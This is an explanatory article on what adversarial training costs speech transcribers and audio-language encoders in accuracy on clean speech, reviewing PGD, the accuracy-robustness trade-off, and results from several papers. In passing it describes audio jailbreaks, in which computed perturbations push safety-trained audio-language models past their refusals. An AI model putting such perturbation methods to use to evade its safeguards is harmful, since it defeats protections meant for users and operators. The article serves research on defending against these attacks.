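# What adversarial training costs speech encoders in transcription and audio understanding

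## Speech encoders, adversarial training and the measurement of cost

A speech encoder is a neural network that turns recorded sound into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers that other networks take as input. In a transcriber, another component turns the vectors into text. In an audio-language model, a large language model uses them to answer spoken questions or describe the sounds in a recording. Small, deliberately computed changes to the audio can make either system fail. Adversarial training, which means training a model on audio changed in this way, makes these failures rarer, but the resulting encoder usually does somewhat worse on ordinary recordings and takes several times longer to train. How much worse it does depends partly on what it is compared with.

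### From sound to vectors

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, the transcriber that OpenAI released that year. Whisper resamples all audio to 16,000 samples per second and computes a log-Mel spectrogram, which records the energy in 80 frequency bands over 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds. The encoder passes this spectrogram through two convolution layers, the second of which halves the number of time steps, and then through a stack of Transformer blocks. It produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds, or 1,500 vectors for each 30-second clip that Whisper processes. A decoder as deep as the encoder then generates the transcript piece by piece from these vectors and the text it has already produced.

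The other common design takes the raw waveform as input instead of a spectrogram. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) pass the waveform through seven convolutional blocks, which also yield a vector about every 20 milliseconds, and a Transformer then mixes in information from the rest of the recording. They first train the network without transcripts by hiding about half of the time steps and having it pick out the right sound unit for each gap from among 100 wrong ones. For transcription, they add a single linear layer that gives each character a probability at each time step, and train with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss that needs no timing labels. The model has essentially no separate text decoder, so the encoder does nearly all of the transcription.

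Most audio-language models use an existing encoder. The usual arrangement, described in the *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026), has a frozen encoder, a small adapter that maps its vectors into the language model's vector space, and the language model itself. The adapter can be as small as a two-layer network, as in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), where it follows an encoder descended from Whisper. According to *ALARM* (2026), earlier audio-language models largely rely on Whisper alone for speech and every other kind of sound. *ALARM* combines four encoders because Whisper's training on transcription suits it poorly to music. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) treats an encoder's weaknesses as shared, because the encoder is the only path from the sound to the language model and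 many systems reuse the same open encoder. For the same reasons, those systems also share any loss of accuracy in the encoder.

### How a small disturbance becomes a wrong answer

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the audio, computed to make a model fail. An attacker changing text must choose from a finite set of characters or tokens, but audio is continuous and, as *Spirit* (2025) points out, allows a far larger range of changes. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate, for each of the 16,000 samples in a second of speech, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error. Each change is tiny, but together they shift the encoder's vectors far enough that the decoder produces different words.

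Adversarial perturbations can greatly increase transcription errors. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a mid-sized Whisper model on Polish. It made 9.6 errors per hundred words on clean recordings and 86.7 on perturbed ones. They computed the perturbations on the public Whisper model, without using the fine-tuned model's weights, which makes this a transfer attack. A white-box attack uses the weights of the target model.

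An attacker can also target the answer an audio-language model gives. Safety training can teach such a model to refuse a spoken request for help with a crime. *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) computed perturbations that pushed models trained this way towards an agreeable opening phrase, after which a model tends to comply. The attacks succeeded about 90% of the time with full access to the weights, and about 10% of the time when the perturbation was transferred from another model. The transferred attacks were much weaker than in the Polish result, which is not surprising, because a jailbreak needs a particular kind of answer, whereas any wrong words will spoil a transcript. The Polish model under attack was also a direct descendant of the public model used to compute the perturbations.

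### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, working with image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for the recording, $y$ for the correct output, $L$ for the loss and $S$ for the set of permitted perturbations $\delta$. The inner maximum is an attack that finds the permitted perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed recording.

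No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from the original recording, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every audio sample, move each sample a fixed small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pull the result back inside the permitted set if it has strayed out. Then they repeat:

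$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of the gradient, and $\Pi$ projects the result back into the permitted set. A jailbreak attack runs the same loop with a minus sign, to lower the loss on the answer the attacker wants.

If the loss were small for every permitted perturbation, the model would by definition be safe against all of them. PGD finds only some of these perturbations, so the guarantee depends on how well it searches. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several small images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The evidence for speech is more limited but consistent with this. On the Polish models that Nafez and colleagues had hardened, seven other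 transferred attacks, including 1,000-step PGD, produced error rates within two points of the rate caused by their own 50-step PGD.

Developers apply the objective at different places in the system, which affects where performance can suffer. Nafez and colleagues train whole transcribers on transcribed speech, with ten PGD steps for each adversarial example. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, train only the encoder and use no labels. Their inner step looks for the perturbation that moves the encoder's internal vectors furthest, and their outer step reduces that movement. Shrinking all the encoder's outputs towards zero would also reduce it, so they add a preservation term to the loss, which keeps the vectors for clean speech close to those of the original encoder. Alexos, Peri and colleagues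 (2025), in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, train the complete speech-and-language system, alternating a pass over perturbed harmful requests, paired with refusals, with a pass over harmless spoken questions. (A year earlier, Peri's group had set adversarial training aside as computationally impractical for large language models.) All three start from pretrained models, so all are forms of adversarial fine-tuning.

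### Noise augmentation and a misleading name

Developers have long used noise augmentation, mixing training recordings with street sounds, music or other voices chosen without regard to the model. For adversarial training, they instead compute the disturbance from the model's current weights and recompute it as the weights change.

For small perturbations, the loss changes by approximately the sum, over all audio samples, of the gradient times the change in that sample. An attacker chooses the sign of each change so that all the terms add up, whereas the signs in random noise are random, so most of the terms cancel. If the gradient is about equally large at each of $n$ samples, the attacker's perturbation raises the loss about $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as a typical random one of the same loudness. For one second of audio at 16,000 samples per second, that is a factor of about 126. Real gradients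 are less even, so the true factor is smaller but still large.

Adding noise during pretraining gave the encoder WavLM almost no protection against adversarial attacks on spoken keyword recognition. WavLM's developers added background noise and overlapping speech, but the encoder otherwise largely follows the design and loss of an older one, HuBERT, according to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026). When Mousavi and colleagues attacked both, WavLM's accuracy dropped from 96.1% to 7.5%, and HuBERT's from 94.2% to 5.9%. Peri and colleagues used an encoder's tolerance of random noise as a defence. They add white noise to incoming audio, which masks the attacker's carefully designed pattern while leaving the speech usable. This is not adversarial training either, because it changes the input and leaves the weights alone.

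Domain-adversarial training is a different method, despite the similar name. *SISER* (2026), a system for recognising emotion in speech, uses it without perturbing the audio. The adversary is a second network trained to identify the speaker from the encoder's vectors. Training alternates between improving this classifier and changing the encoder so that the classifier fails, so that the vectors carry emotion but not the speaker's identity. This deliberate loss of speaker information would count as damage in an encoder trained to resist perturbations.

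### How loud is the disturbance?

Researchers state the limit on a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to the power of the perturbation, in decibels. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. Because power grows with the square of amplitude, a perturbation at an SNR of $S$ decibels has $10^{-S/20}$ times the amplitude of the speech. At 30 dB, the limit that Mousavi and colleagues use, the perturbation has about 3.2% of the speech's amplitude and a thousandth of its power. Nafez and colleagues test at 27 dB, or about 4.5% of the amplitude, and train at 22 dB, or about 7.9%. They can use louder perturbations in training because no listener has to be fooled, and the extra loudness makes up for the short ten-step search. Jailbreaks seem to need much quieter perturbations. Alexos and colleagues put no explicit limit on their attack and still measured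 an SNR of more than 50 dB, which is less than a third of one percent of the speech's amplitude.

At the same number of decibels, Nafez and colleagues set a strictly tighter limit on the perturbation than Mousavi and colleagues do. Mousavi and colleagues limit its total energy over a whole recording, so an attacker can concentrate it in one loud burst. Nafez and colleagues limit every sample to the stated fraction of the recording's average level, so the perturbation has to spread out.

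A high SNR doesn't guarantee that the noise is inaudible, as Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge. Nafez and colleagues ran automatic quality measures on about four hours of their 27 dB audio. Intelligibility scored 0.97 out of 1, but perceived quality scored only 3.0 out of about 4.5, mostly because of a faint hiss in the pauses between words.

### Word error rate

The standard measure for transcripts is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose the correct transcript is "please turn off the kitchen light before you go out" and a transcriber returns "please turn on the kitchen light right before you go". It has substituted "on" for "off", inserted "right" and dropped "out", which is three errors over ten words, or a WER of 30%. WER gives the first error, which reverses the instruction,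 the same weight as the second, which is harmless.

Word error rate can exceed 100% because it counts insertions. If a model transcribes ten words as fifteen wrong ones, it makes ten substitutions and five insertions, which gives an error rate of 150%. Transcription models under attack produce output like this.

Radford and colleagues found that WER also counts harmless differences in style as errors. On several datasets, standardising the text before scoring cut WER by up to half, usually because of a quirk such as how the reference transcripts split contractions. A difference of one or two points may therefore mean nothing between papers with different text-cleaning rules, though it can mean a lot within a paper that uses one set of rules.

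A rise in WER from 5% to 6% is one percentage point in absolute terms and 20% in relative terms. Readers need the starting value to convert between the two. For tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, such as naming the speaker, accuracy replaces WER. Robust accuracy is the share of examples that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Mousavi and colleagues count an example only if the model classifies it correctly under all four of their attacks.

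### Clean cost and its baseline

The clean cost of adversarial training is the loss of performance on unperturbed input, relative to the same model trained on the same data without adversarial examples. This baseline matters because training on the extra data can itself improve performance. Before any fine-tuning, the public version of the Polish Whisper model had a WER of 15.3% on clean recordings. Adversarial fine-tuning on about 30 hours of Polish speech lowered it to 12.9%, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same speech lowered it to 9.6%. The clean cost is therefore 3.3 points, or 34% in relative terms, even though the adversarially trained model outperformed the public one.

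Adversarial fine-tuning taught the model more about Polish recordings of this kind, which lowered the WER, but it also made the model resist perturbations, which raised it. A comparison with the public model shows only the combined effect. Nafez and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested four models in three languages. In all twelve combinations, standard adversarial fine-tuning did better on clean speech than the public model but worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

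Mousavi and colleagues compare their hardened encoders with the originals by training the same kind of classifier on each, using the same labelled data. The comparison is imperfect because each hardened encoder was also trained on 100 hours of extra speech. But that speech was unlabelled, and the loss rewarded only stability and closeness to the original encoder, so the extra training seems unlikely to have hidden a drop in performance as the Polish transcripts did.

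If a paper reports results only for the public model and the adversarially trained one, the difference between them is still a lower bound on the cost of adversarial training on clean audio, provided that ordinary fine-tuning would have improved results on that test. Fine-tuning nearly always helps on recordings like the training data, but it may not help on unfamiliar ones, because fine-tuned models can rely on quirks of one dataset, a danger that Radford and colleagues stress. If ordinary fine-tuning would have made results worse, the difference overstates the cost.

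## Why resistance to perturbations can lower ordinary accuracy

The loss in ordinary accuracy might come from shortcomings in training, which better methods could fix, or from the data, in which case no method could fix it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that it can come from the data. They constructed a classification problem in which no model can be both very accurate and robust, however many examples it learns from.

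### A worked case

In one instance of their problem, a model has to choose between two equally likely answers, +1 and −1, using 101 measurements. The first equals the correct answer 90% of the time and the wrong answer the other 10%. The other hundred are weak features. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.2 if the correct answer is +1 and on −0.2 if it is −1. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 58% of the time. Averaging all hundred cancels most of the noise. The average is still centred on 0.2 or −0.2, but its standard deviation is only 0.1, so it has the correct sign 97.7% of the time.

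Suppose an attacker can shift every measurement by up to 0.4. The first measurement can fall from 1 to 0.6, which doesn't change its sign. The average of the weak features can fall from 0.2 to −0.2, and its sign is then correct only 2.3% of the time. No other way of combining the weak features would help, because the shift gives them exactly the distribution they would have if the other answer were correct. A robust classifier therefore uses only the first measurement and gets 90%, with or without an attack. The best ordinary classifier uses all 101 measurements and gets 98.8% on clean data but 6.7% under this attack. In this problem, robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by 8.8 points.

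Compromises between these two classifiers work poorly. To exceed 90% accuracy on clean data, a classifier has to follow the weak features in some of the cases where they contradict the first measurement. This helps on clean data in the 10% of cases where the first measurement is wrong, but an attacker can produce identical contradictions in the 90% of cases where it is right. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the first measurement is right with probability $p$, a classifier with a clean error rate of $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$. Here the factor is 9, so each point of clean accuracy above 90% lowers the maximum robust accuracy by nine points. At 95% clean accuracy, the maximum is 45%.

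The proof depends on the strong feature being imperfect, since otherwise a classifier would not need the weak ones. It also assumes that the attacker can shift the weak features by at least twice their mean. If the attacker could shift them by at most 0.1 instead of 0.4, the weak features alone would still give the right answer 84% of the time under attack, and a robust classifier could keep using them.

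Image classifiers show much the same pattern as the example. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, an ordinary network reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarially trained versions reached 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% when the permitted change per pixel was 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255. Adding clean images to the training of the 8-level version raised its clean accuracy by 5.2 points but lowered its robust accuracy by 4.4, so it mostly exchanged one kind of accuracy for the other. With very few training examples, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, but the benefit faded as the training set grew. Adversarial training may therefore reduce clean accuracy less when a model is fine-tuned on a few dozen hours of speech than when it is trained on a much larger set.

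### Is the loss inevitable?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real data do not resemble this example. They measured the distance between the closest images with different labels in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest pair differs by 0.212 in some pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while attackers are usually allowed to change each pixel by at most 0.031. In the other datasets, the distance was also more than twice the usual limit, except for a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

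Yang and colleagues then prove that such gaps between classes are enough for a robust and accurate classifier to exist. Suppose that examples of different classes always lie at least $2r$ apart, and that the classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves an input less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the answer doesn't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy. The methods that gave the most robustness also did much worse on test images than on training images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed that difference.

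The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they look. Data from the worked case would pass the same test, even though no classifier for that problem is both accurate and robust. The probability that two random examples with different answers lie within 0.8 of each other on all hundred weak features is about one in $10^{38}$, so no realistic sample would contain such a pair. With many features, individual examples are nearly always far apart even when the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples can't establish separation for the underlying distribution. A similar measurement on speech recordings would be even weaker evidence, because ten seconds of speech contains 160,000 audio samples.

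Human hearing is a better reason for optimism about speech, because if listeners can still make out every word in a perturbed recording, the information needed to transcribe it has survived. Tsipras and colleagues respond to this sort of argument by pointing out that people score below models on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore fragile features that models use. Even where a robust and accurate solution exists, a model that depends on fragile features will lose accuracy when training stops it from using them.

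A shortage of data could also lower clean accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues) shows that even in a simple model of the data, robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In that model, unlike the worked case, enough data allows both accuracy and robustness. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists two remedies that improve the trade-off: additional unlabelled data and TRADES, a training loss that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. Neither has eliminated the loss of accuracy in practice. When *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same architecture, the robust models still had substantially lower clean accuracy. An inherent trade-off, too little data and poor training methods could each help explain this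 gap, and probably all three contribute.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on sensitivity

The linear approximation that explains why computed perturbations do more damage than random noise also shows how adversarial training makes a model give up weak features. If the attacker can change each audio sample by up to $\varepsilon$, the loss can rise by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient, written $\|\nabla_x L\|_1$. With this estimate in place of the inner maximum, the training objective becomes

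$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1\big]$$

Adversarial training is roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on how strongly the loss responds to changes in the audio. If the perturbation's total energy is limited, rather than its size at each waveform sample, the penalty uses the Euclidean length of the loss's gradient with respect to the audio.

In the worked case, a linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.2 on average to the correct answer's lead, while each unit on the first measurement, the strong feature, adds 0.8. An attacker can subtract 0.4 per unit of weight on either. Adversarial training therefore removes all the weight from the weak features and keeps it on the strong one. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same effect in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten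 fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels only faintly connected to the answer, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose connection fell below a threshold that depended on $\varepsilon$.

The formula is only an approximation for deep networks. If the loss were linear, one gradient step would find the worst perturbation, and developers would not need ten. Nafez and colleagues, who use the formula to analyse transcribers, defend it by citing earlier evidence that first-order effects explain much of networks' vulnerability and by noting that their test perturbations are small. But their training perturbations are 1.8 times as large as their test perturbations. The formula is more useful for explaining why accuracy on clean audio falls than for predicting how much it will fall.

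### Long transcripts and attacks on a fixed model

Nafez and colleagues argue that this penalty is too broad for transcription. An image classifier makes a single choice, often among a few classes, whereas Whisper chooses each token of the transcript from more than 50,000 words and pieces of words, and its loss covers all those choices. The penalty therefore applies to any change in the audio that would make any correct token less likely. Small differences in sound also distinguish words, so a model that responds less to all small differences may have trouble telling words apart.

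This is plausible, but their own results don't fit it neatly. A wav2vec 2.0 model, which predicts only characters, lost more clean accuracy under standard adversarial fine-tuning than the mid-sized Whisper in all three languages (in Polish, for example, WER rose by 5.1 points against 3.3). The models also differ in size and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't refute the argument, but it does suggest that vocabulary size is not the main cause.

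Their remedy starts from what the attacker has. If a company fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private, an attacker can compute perturbations only on the public one. Nafez and colleagues therefore compute their training perturbations on a frozen copy of the public model and teach the fine-tuned model to transcribe the perturbed recordings correctly. To first order, the objective becomes

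$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L_t(x)+\varepsilon\,\nabla_x L_t(x)\cdot u_b(x)\big]$$

where $L_t$ is the loss of the fine-tuned (target) model and $u_b(x)$ is the direction that raises the public (base) model's loss fastest. In place of the whole gradient, the penalty now covers only its component along one direction for each recording. When fine-tuning begins, the two models are identical and so are the two penalties. As training continues, the fine-tuned model can reduce the narrower penalty by becoming sensitive in other directions, without becoming less sensitive overall. Standard adversarial training would find those directions and penalise them too.

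Compared with standard adversarial fine-tuning, the narrower penalty lowered clean WER by 1.4 to 3.2 points in all nine combinations of language and model tested. It also gave better protection against attacks computed on the public model, and training the standard version for twice as long did not close the gap. However, it left the models more vulnerable to other attacks. When the attacker had the fine-tuned model's own weights, WER was 7 to 9 points higher than with the standard version. Part of the improvement in clean accuracy therefore comes from defending against a narrower range of attacks.

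Nafez and colleagues add a second kind of perturbation, computed from both models' gradients, to recover some of the wider protection. The public model's gradient has more weight in the early steps, and the two have equal weight by the tenth. Each update uses one of the two kinds of perturbation, chosen at random with equal probability. Adding the second kind raised Whisper's clean WER by nearly two points in Polish and Portuguese, so the broader defence again reduced accuracy more, but it raised the WER of two CTC models by at most half a point.

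### Keeping the original vectors

Fine-tuning can also cause damage largely unrelated to weak features. It can overwrite abilities the encoder learned in pretraining, and a language model or classifier built for the old vectors then receives unfamiliar ones. A preservation term, which keeps the new vectors close to the old ones, limits this damage. But if the old vectors depend on weak features that an attacker can reverse, no encoder can both reproduce those vectors exactly and resist the attack.

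The idea has a close precedent in vision. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that produce similar vectors for an image and a matching description. Many vision-language models use its image encoder without retraining it, much as audio-language models use Whisper's. An earlier robust version of CLIP, TeCoA, was trained to classify perturbed images using the category names of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) identify two problems with this training. First, using a fixed list of names can distort the vectors for everything not on the list. Second, the loss depends only on a vector's direction, so its length can change freely, although vision-language models use the length too.

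Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels. With $\phi$ for the encoder in training and $\phi_0$ for a frozen copy of the original, the loss for an image $x$ is

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

Schlarmann and colleagues train the new encoder on unlabelled images and perturbed versions $z$ of them, found with ten PGD steps. The training target is the original encoder's final output for the clean image. They then put the new encoder into existing vision-language models without changing anything else.

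A single term in this loss both trains the encoder to resist perturbations and preserves its original behaviour. The permitted perturbations include no change at all, so the clean output can never be further from the original than the worst perturbed one. If the loss reached zero, clean behaviour would be unchanged. It doesn't reach zero, but Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if the new vector differs from the original by 10% of the original's length, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 0.2. That could still change the answer when two descriptions fit an image almost equally well.

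FARE still lowered performance on clean images. The vision-language model LLaVA averaged 76.2 over two captioning and two question-answering tests with the original encoder. It averaged 71.1 with a FARE encoder trained at a perturbation limit of 2 brightness levels and 65.0 with one trained at a limit of 4. The corresponding averages for TeCoA were 61.6 and 55.2, so preserving the vectors avoided a good part of the loss. FARE also places no direct constraint on the encoder's intermediate layers. This makes little difference to a model that uses only the final output, but many speech classifiers combine the outputs of several layers.

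Nafez and colleagues add a similar term to their transcription loss, with $h_t$ for the output of the encoder in training, $h_b$ for that of the frozen public model and $d$ for the number of values compared:

$$L_t(x)+4\,L_t(x+\delta)+2.5\cdot\tfrac{1}{d}\,\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\|_2^2$$

This loss needs transcribed recordings, each in a clean and a perturbed version. Training updates the encoder and the text decoder but keeps the public model frozen. The two transcription terms train the model to produce correct text, and the second has four times the weight of the first. The last term pulls the encoder's output for perturbed speech towards the public model's output for clean speech.

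The last term doesn't directly measure how far the clean vectors have moved. Let $g$ be the clean drift, $h_t(x)-h_b(x)$, and let $\Delta$ be the movement that the perturbation causes, $h_t(x+\delta)-h_t(x)$. The squared distance between $h_t(x+\delta)$ and $h_b(x)$ is then $\|\Delta\|^2+\|g\|^2+2\,\Delta\cdot g$, which is zero when the perturbation exactly undoes the drift. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but partial cancellation is possible. In FARE, the maximum also covers the clean input, which limits the drift. Nafez and colleagues choose perturbations that damage the transcript rather than those that move the vectors furthest, so their method doesn't guarantee this limit.

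The term improved protection against attacks computed on the public model in every combination tested, but its effect on clean speech was mixed. In Polish, it lowered Whisper's WER from 12.8% to 12.0% but raised wav2vec 2.0's from 16.4% to 16.8%. One possible reason is that the public model is worse at Polish than an ordinarily fine-tuned one, so staying close to it slows useful learning. Doubling the term's weight raised clean WER for both models, which fits this explanation.

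Mousavi and colleagues have to prepare an encoder for tasks that they don't know in advance. A later developer will freeze the encoder, choose a weighted mixture of its layers and train a small classifier on that mixture. Stabilising only the final output would leave any task that depends on earlier layers exposed. They therefore measure two squared distances at every layer $\ell$. The first, $d_\ell$, is how far the perturbation moves the layer's vectors, and the second, $c_\ell$, is how far the vectors for clean speech have drifted from the original encoder's. With $N$ layers, the objective is

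$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\mathrm{smax}(d_1,\dots,d_N)+\frac{0.2}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}c_\ell\Big]$$

where $\mathrm{smax}$ is a smooth approximation to the largest value. The input is unlabelled speech. The original encoder stays frozen as the reference, and so does a scale for each layer, computed once from the original, without which layers with large values would dominate. Because a weighted average of layers can't move further than the layer that moves most, reducing the largest movement protects every mixture that a later developer might choose. A prediction is safe when the mixture moves less than its distance from the classifier's decision boundary.

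Mousavi and colleagues trained several versions of wav2vec 2.0 to find out which parts of the objective matter, and averaged the results over four classification tasks. A version modelled on FARE lost 3.4 points of clean accuracy and gained 23.2 points of robust accuracy. A version that had a separate preservation term but stabilised only the final layer did almost the same, losing 3.0 points and gaining 22.6. The version trained with the full objective lost only 2.1 points and gained 43.8. Most of the improvement over FARE therefore came from stabilising all the layers, and little came from separating robustness and preservation into two terms.

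Removing the preservation term altogether was much more harmful. Perturbations then moved the vectors 93% less than in the original encoder, the smallest movement of any version, but clean accuracy fell by 20.8 points and the gain in robust accuracy shrank to 13.5 points. To be useful, the vectors must also distinguish one recording from another.

Even with the term in place, the encoder can change in ways that might affect later tasks. The term averages over layers, time steps and all the values in each vector, so training could erase a faint cue to a speaker's mood while barely increasing the term, if the rest of the vector stayed the same. The term also applies only to the training recordings, which come from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. The objective therefore does not directly preserve the encoder's response to music, alarms or other sounds that rarely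 occur in those recordings.

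## Word error rate on clean speech

In most published tests, adversarial fine-tuning raises a current transcriber's WER on ordinary speech by one to five percentage points. At 150 words a minute, a typical pace for a talk, each point adds about 90 errors per hour. One older experiment found a larger loss. Two others found small improvements, but neither is good evidence that adversarial training helps on clean speech.

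### Four models in three languages

Nafez and colleagues made the fullest comparison with a proper baseline. They fine-tuned four public transcription models: the mid-sized Whisper; large-v3-turbo, a faster version of the largest Whisper; a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on 53 languages; and a billion-parameter model from the MMS family, which covers more than 1,000 languages. They trained on about 30 hours of Common Voice recordings in each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, and tested on about four hours in each.

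They fine-tuned every model in every language in three ways: ordinary fine-tuning, standard adversarial fine-tuning, and TransferBreaker, their full method with both kinds of perturbation and the preservation term. The table gives WER averaged over the four models. For the last row, they attacked the models with 27 dB perturbations computed on the public versions.

| Test speech | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard adversarial fine-tuning | TransferBreaker |
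|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, clean | 10.1 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Portuguese, clean | 14.8 | 18.4 | 17.0 |
| Arabic, clean | 24.3 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| All three, clean | 16.4 | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| All three, attacked | 92.6 | 42.8 | 27.8 |

Standard adversarial fine-tuning raised WER on clean speech by an average of 3.9 points, or 24% in relative terms. At 9,000 words an hour, that is about 350 errors on top of the 1,480 the ordinary models make. TransferBreaker raised clean WER by 2.5 points, or 15%, which is about 225 extra errors an hour. With the standard method, Arabic had the largest absolute increase, 4.7 points, but the smallest relative one, about a fifth of its starting WER. Polish WER rose by 3.3 points, or about a third. The absolute increase matters more to someone correcting the transcripts.

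The increase in errors is also large compared with the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the public models had an average word error rate of 24.5% on the same clean recordings. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that by 8.1 points. Standard adversarial fine-tuning kept only about half of this improvement, and TransferBreaker kept about 70%.

With the standard method, the increase in clean WER ranged from 0.3 points for large-v3-turbo in Portuguese to 6.6 points for wav2vec 2.0 in the same language. TransferBreaker had a lower clean WER than the standard method in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was large-v3-turbo in Polish, where its WER was one point higher.

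Nafez and colleagues give no error bars, because repeating the training would have been too expensive. Four hours of speech contain roughly 30,000 words, so if errors were independent, a WER of 16% would vary by chance by about 0.2 points in either direction. The true uncertainty is larger, because errors cluster in difficult recordings and a second training run would give a slightly different model. A difference of 0.3 points in one language could be chance, but an average loss of 3.9 points, with a loss in all 12 combinations, is very unlikely to be.

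### What kind of errors are added?

The character error rate, which counts errors in characters instead of words, gives some idea of how far the extra wrong words are from the correct ones. On average, it rose from 4.3% to 5.7% with standard adversarial fine-tuning and to 5.2% with TransferBreaker. In the two Whisper models, the ratio of character error to word error was 0.27 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.50 for the errors that standard adversarial fine-tuning added. In the two CTC models, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, the corresponding ratios were closer, at 0.25 and 0.30.

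The extra errors in the CTC models look much like the old ones, mostly words with a few wrong letters. In Whisper, they seem more often to be whole words that are wrong, missing or invented. This is an inference from averages, since Nafez and colleagues did not sort the errors on clean speech by type, but it fits how the models fail under attack. In one of their examples, the speaker says in Portuguese that a train arrived ten minutes late, and Whisper outputs a line crediting a community of volunteers for the subtitles and thanking the viewer for watching. The CTC models break words into misspelled fragments instead, because they have no text decoder to continue a sentence fluently. A reader can spot a misspelled word without hearing the recording but can't spot a plausible wrong word, so a point of WER may do more harm in Whisper.

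Adversarial training reduces the total number of errors only if attacks are common enough. TransferBreaker adds 2.5 points on each clean recording and removes 64.8 on each attacked one, so it breaks even when about one recording in 27 is attacked. For standard adversarial fine-tuning, the figure is about one in 14. Hardly any transcription service is likely to face attacks that often, so the case for adversarially training a transcriber has to rest on some errors mattering much more than others, for example because an attacker wants to keep a particular conversation out of a searchable record.

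### How much the training settings matter

Besides TransferBreaker's usual weight of 4 on the loss for perturbed speech, Nafez and colleagues tried 2 and 6 on the Polish recordings:

| Weight on perturbed speech | Whisper, clean | Whisper, attacked | wav2vec 2.0, clean | wav2vec 2.0, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.5 | 25.9 | 16.1 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 24.2 | 16.8 | 24.8 |
| 6 | 13.2 | 24.8 | 17.4 | 24.9 |

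The mid-sized Whisper had a clean WER of 9.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Raising the weight on perturbed speech from 2 to 4 increased its clean WER by half a point and reduced its WER under attack by 1.7 points. Raising the weight again to 6 added a further 1.2 points to clean WER without improving WER under attack, so beyond some point extra weight only does harm. But even a weight of 2 increased clean WER by 1.9 points for this model and 3.9 for wav2vec 2.0. Nafez and colleagues did not try a weight below 2, so it's unclear how much of this increase a lower weight would remove.

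Longer training recovers little of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on clean speech. Doubling the standard method's training from four passes over the data to eight lowered clean WER in Polish from 12.9% to 12.5% for Whisper and from 17.3% to 17.0% for wav2vec 2.0. Ordinary fine-tuning might also have improved with four more passes, in which case the gap between the two methods shrank by even less than these figures suggest.

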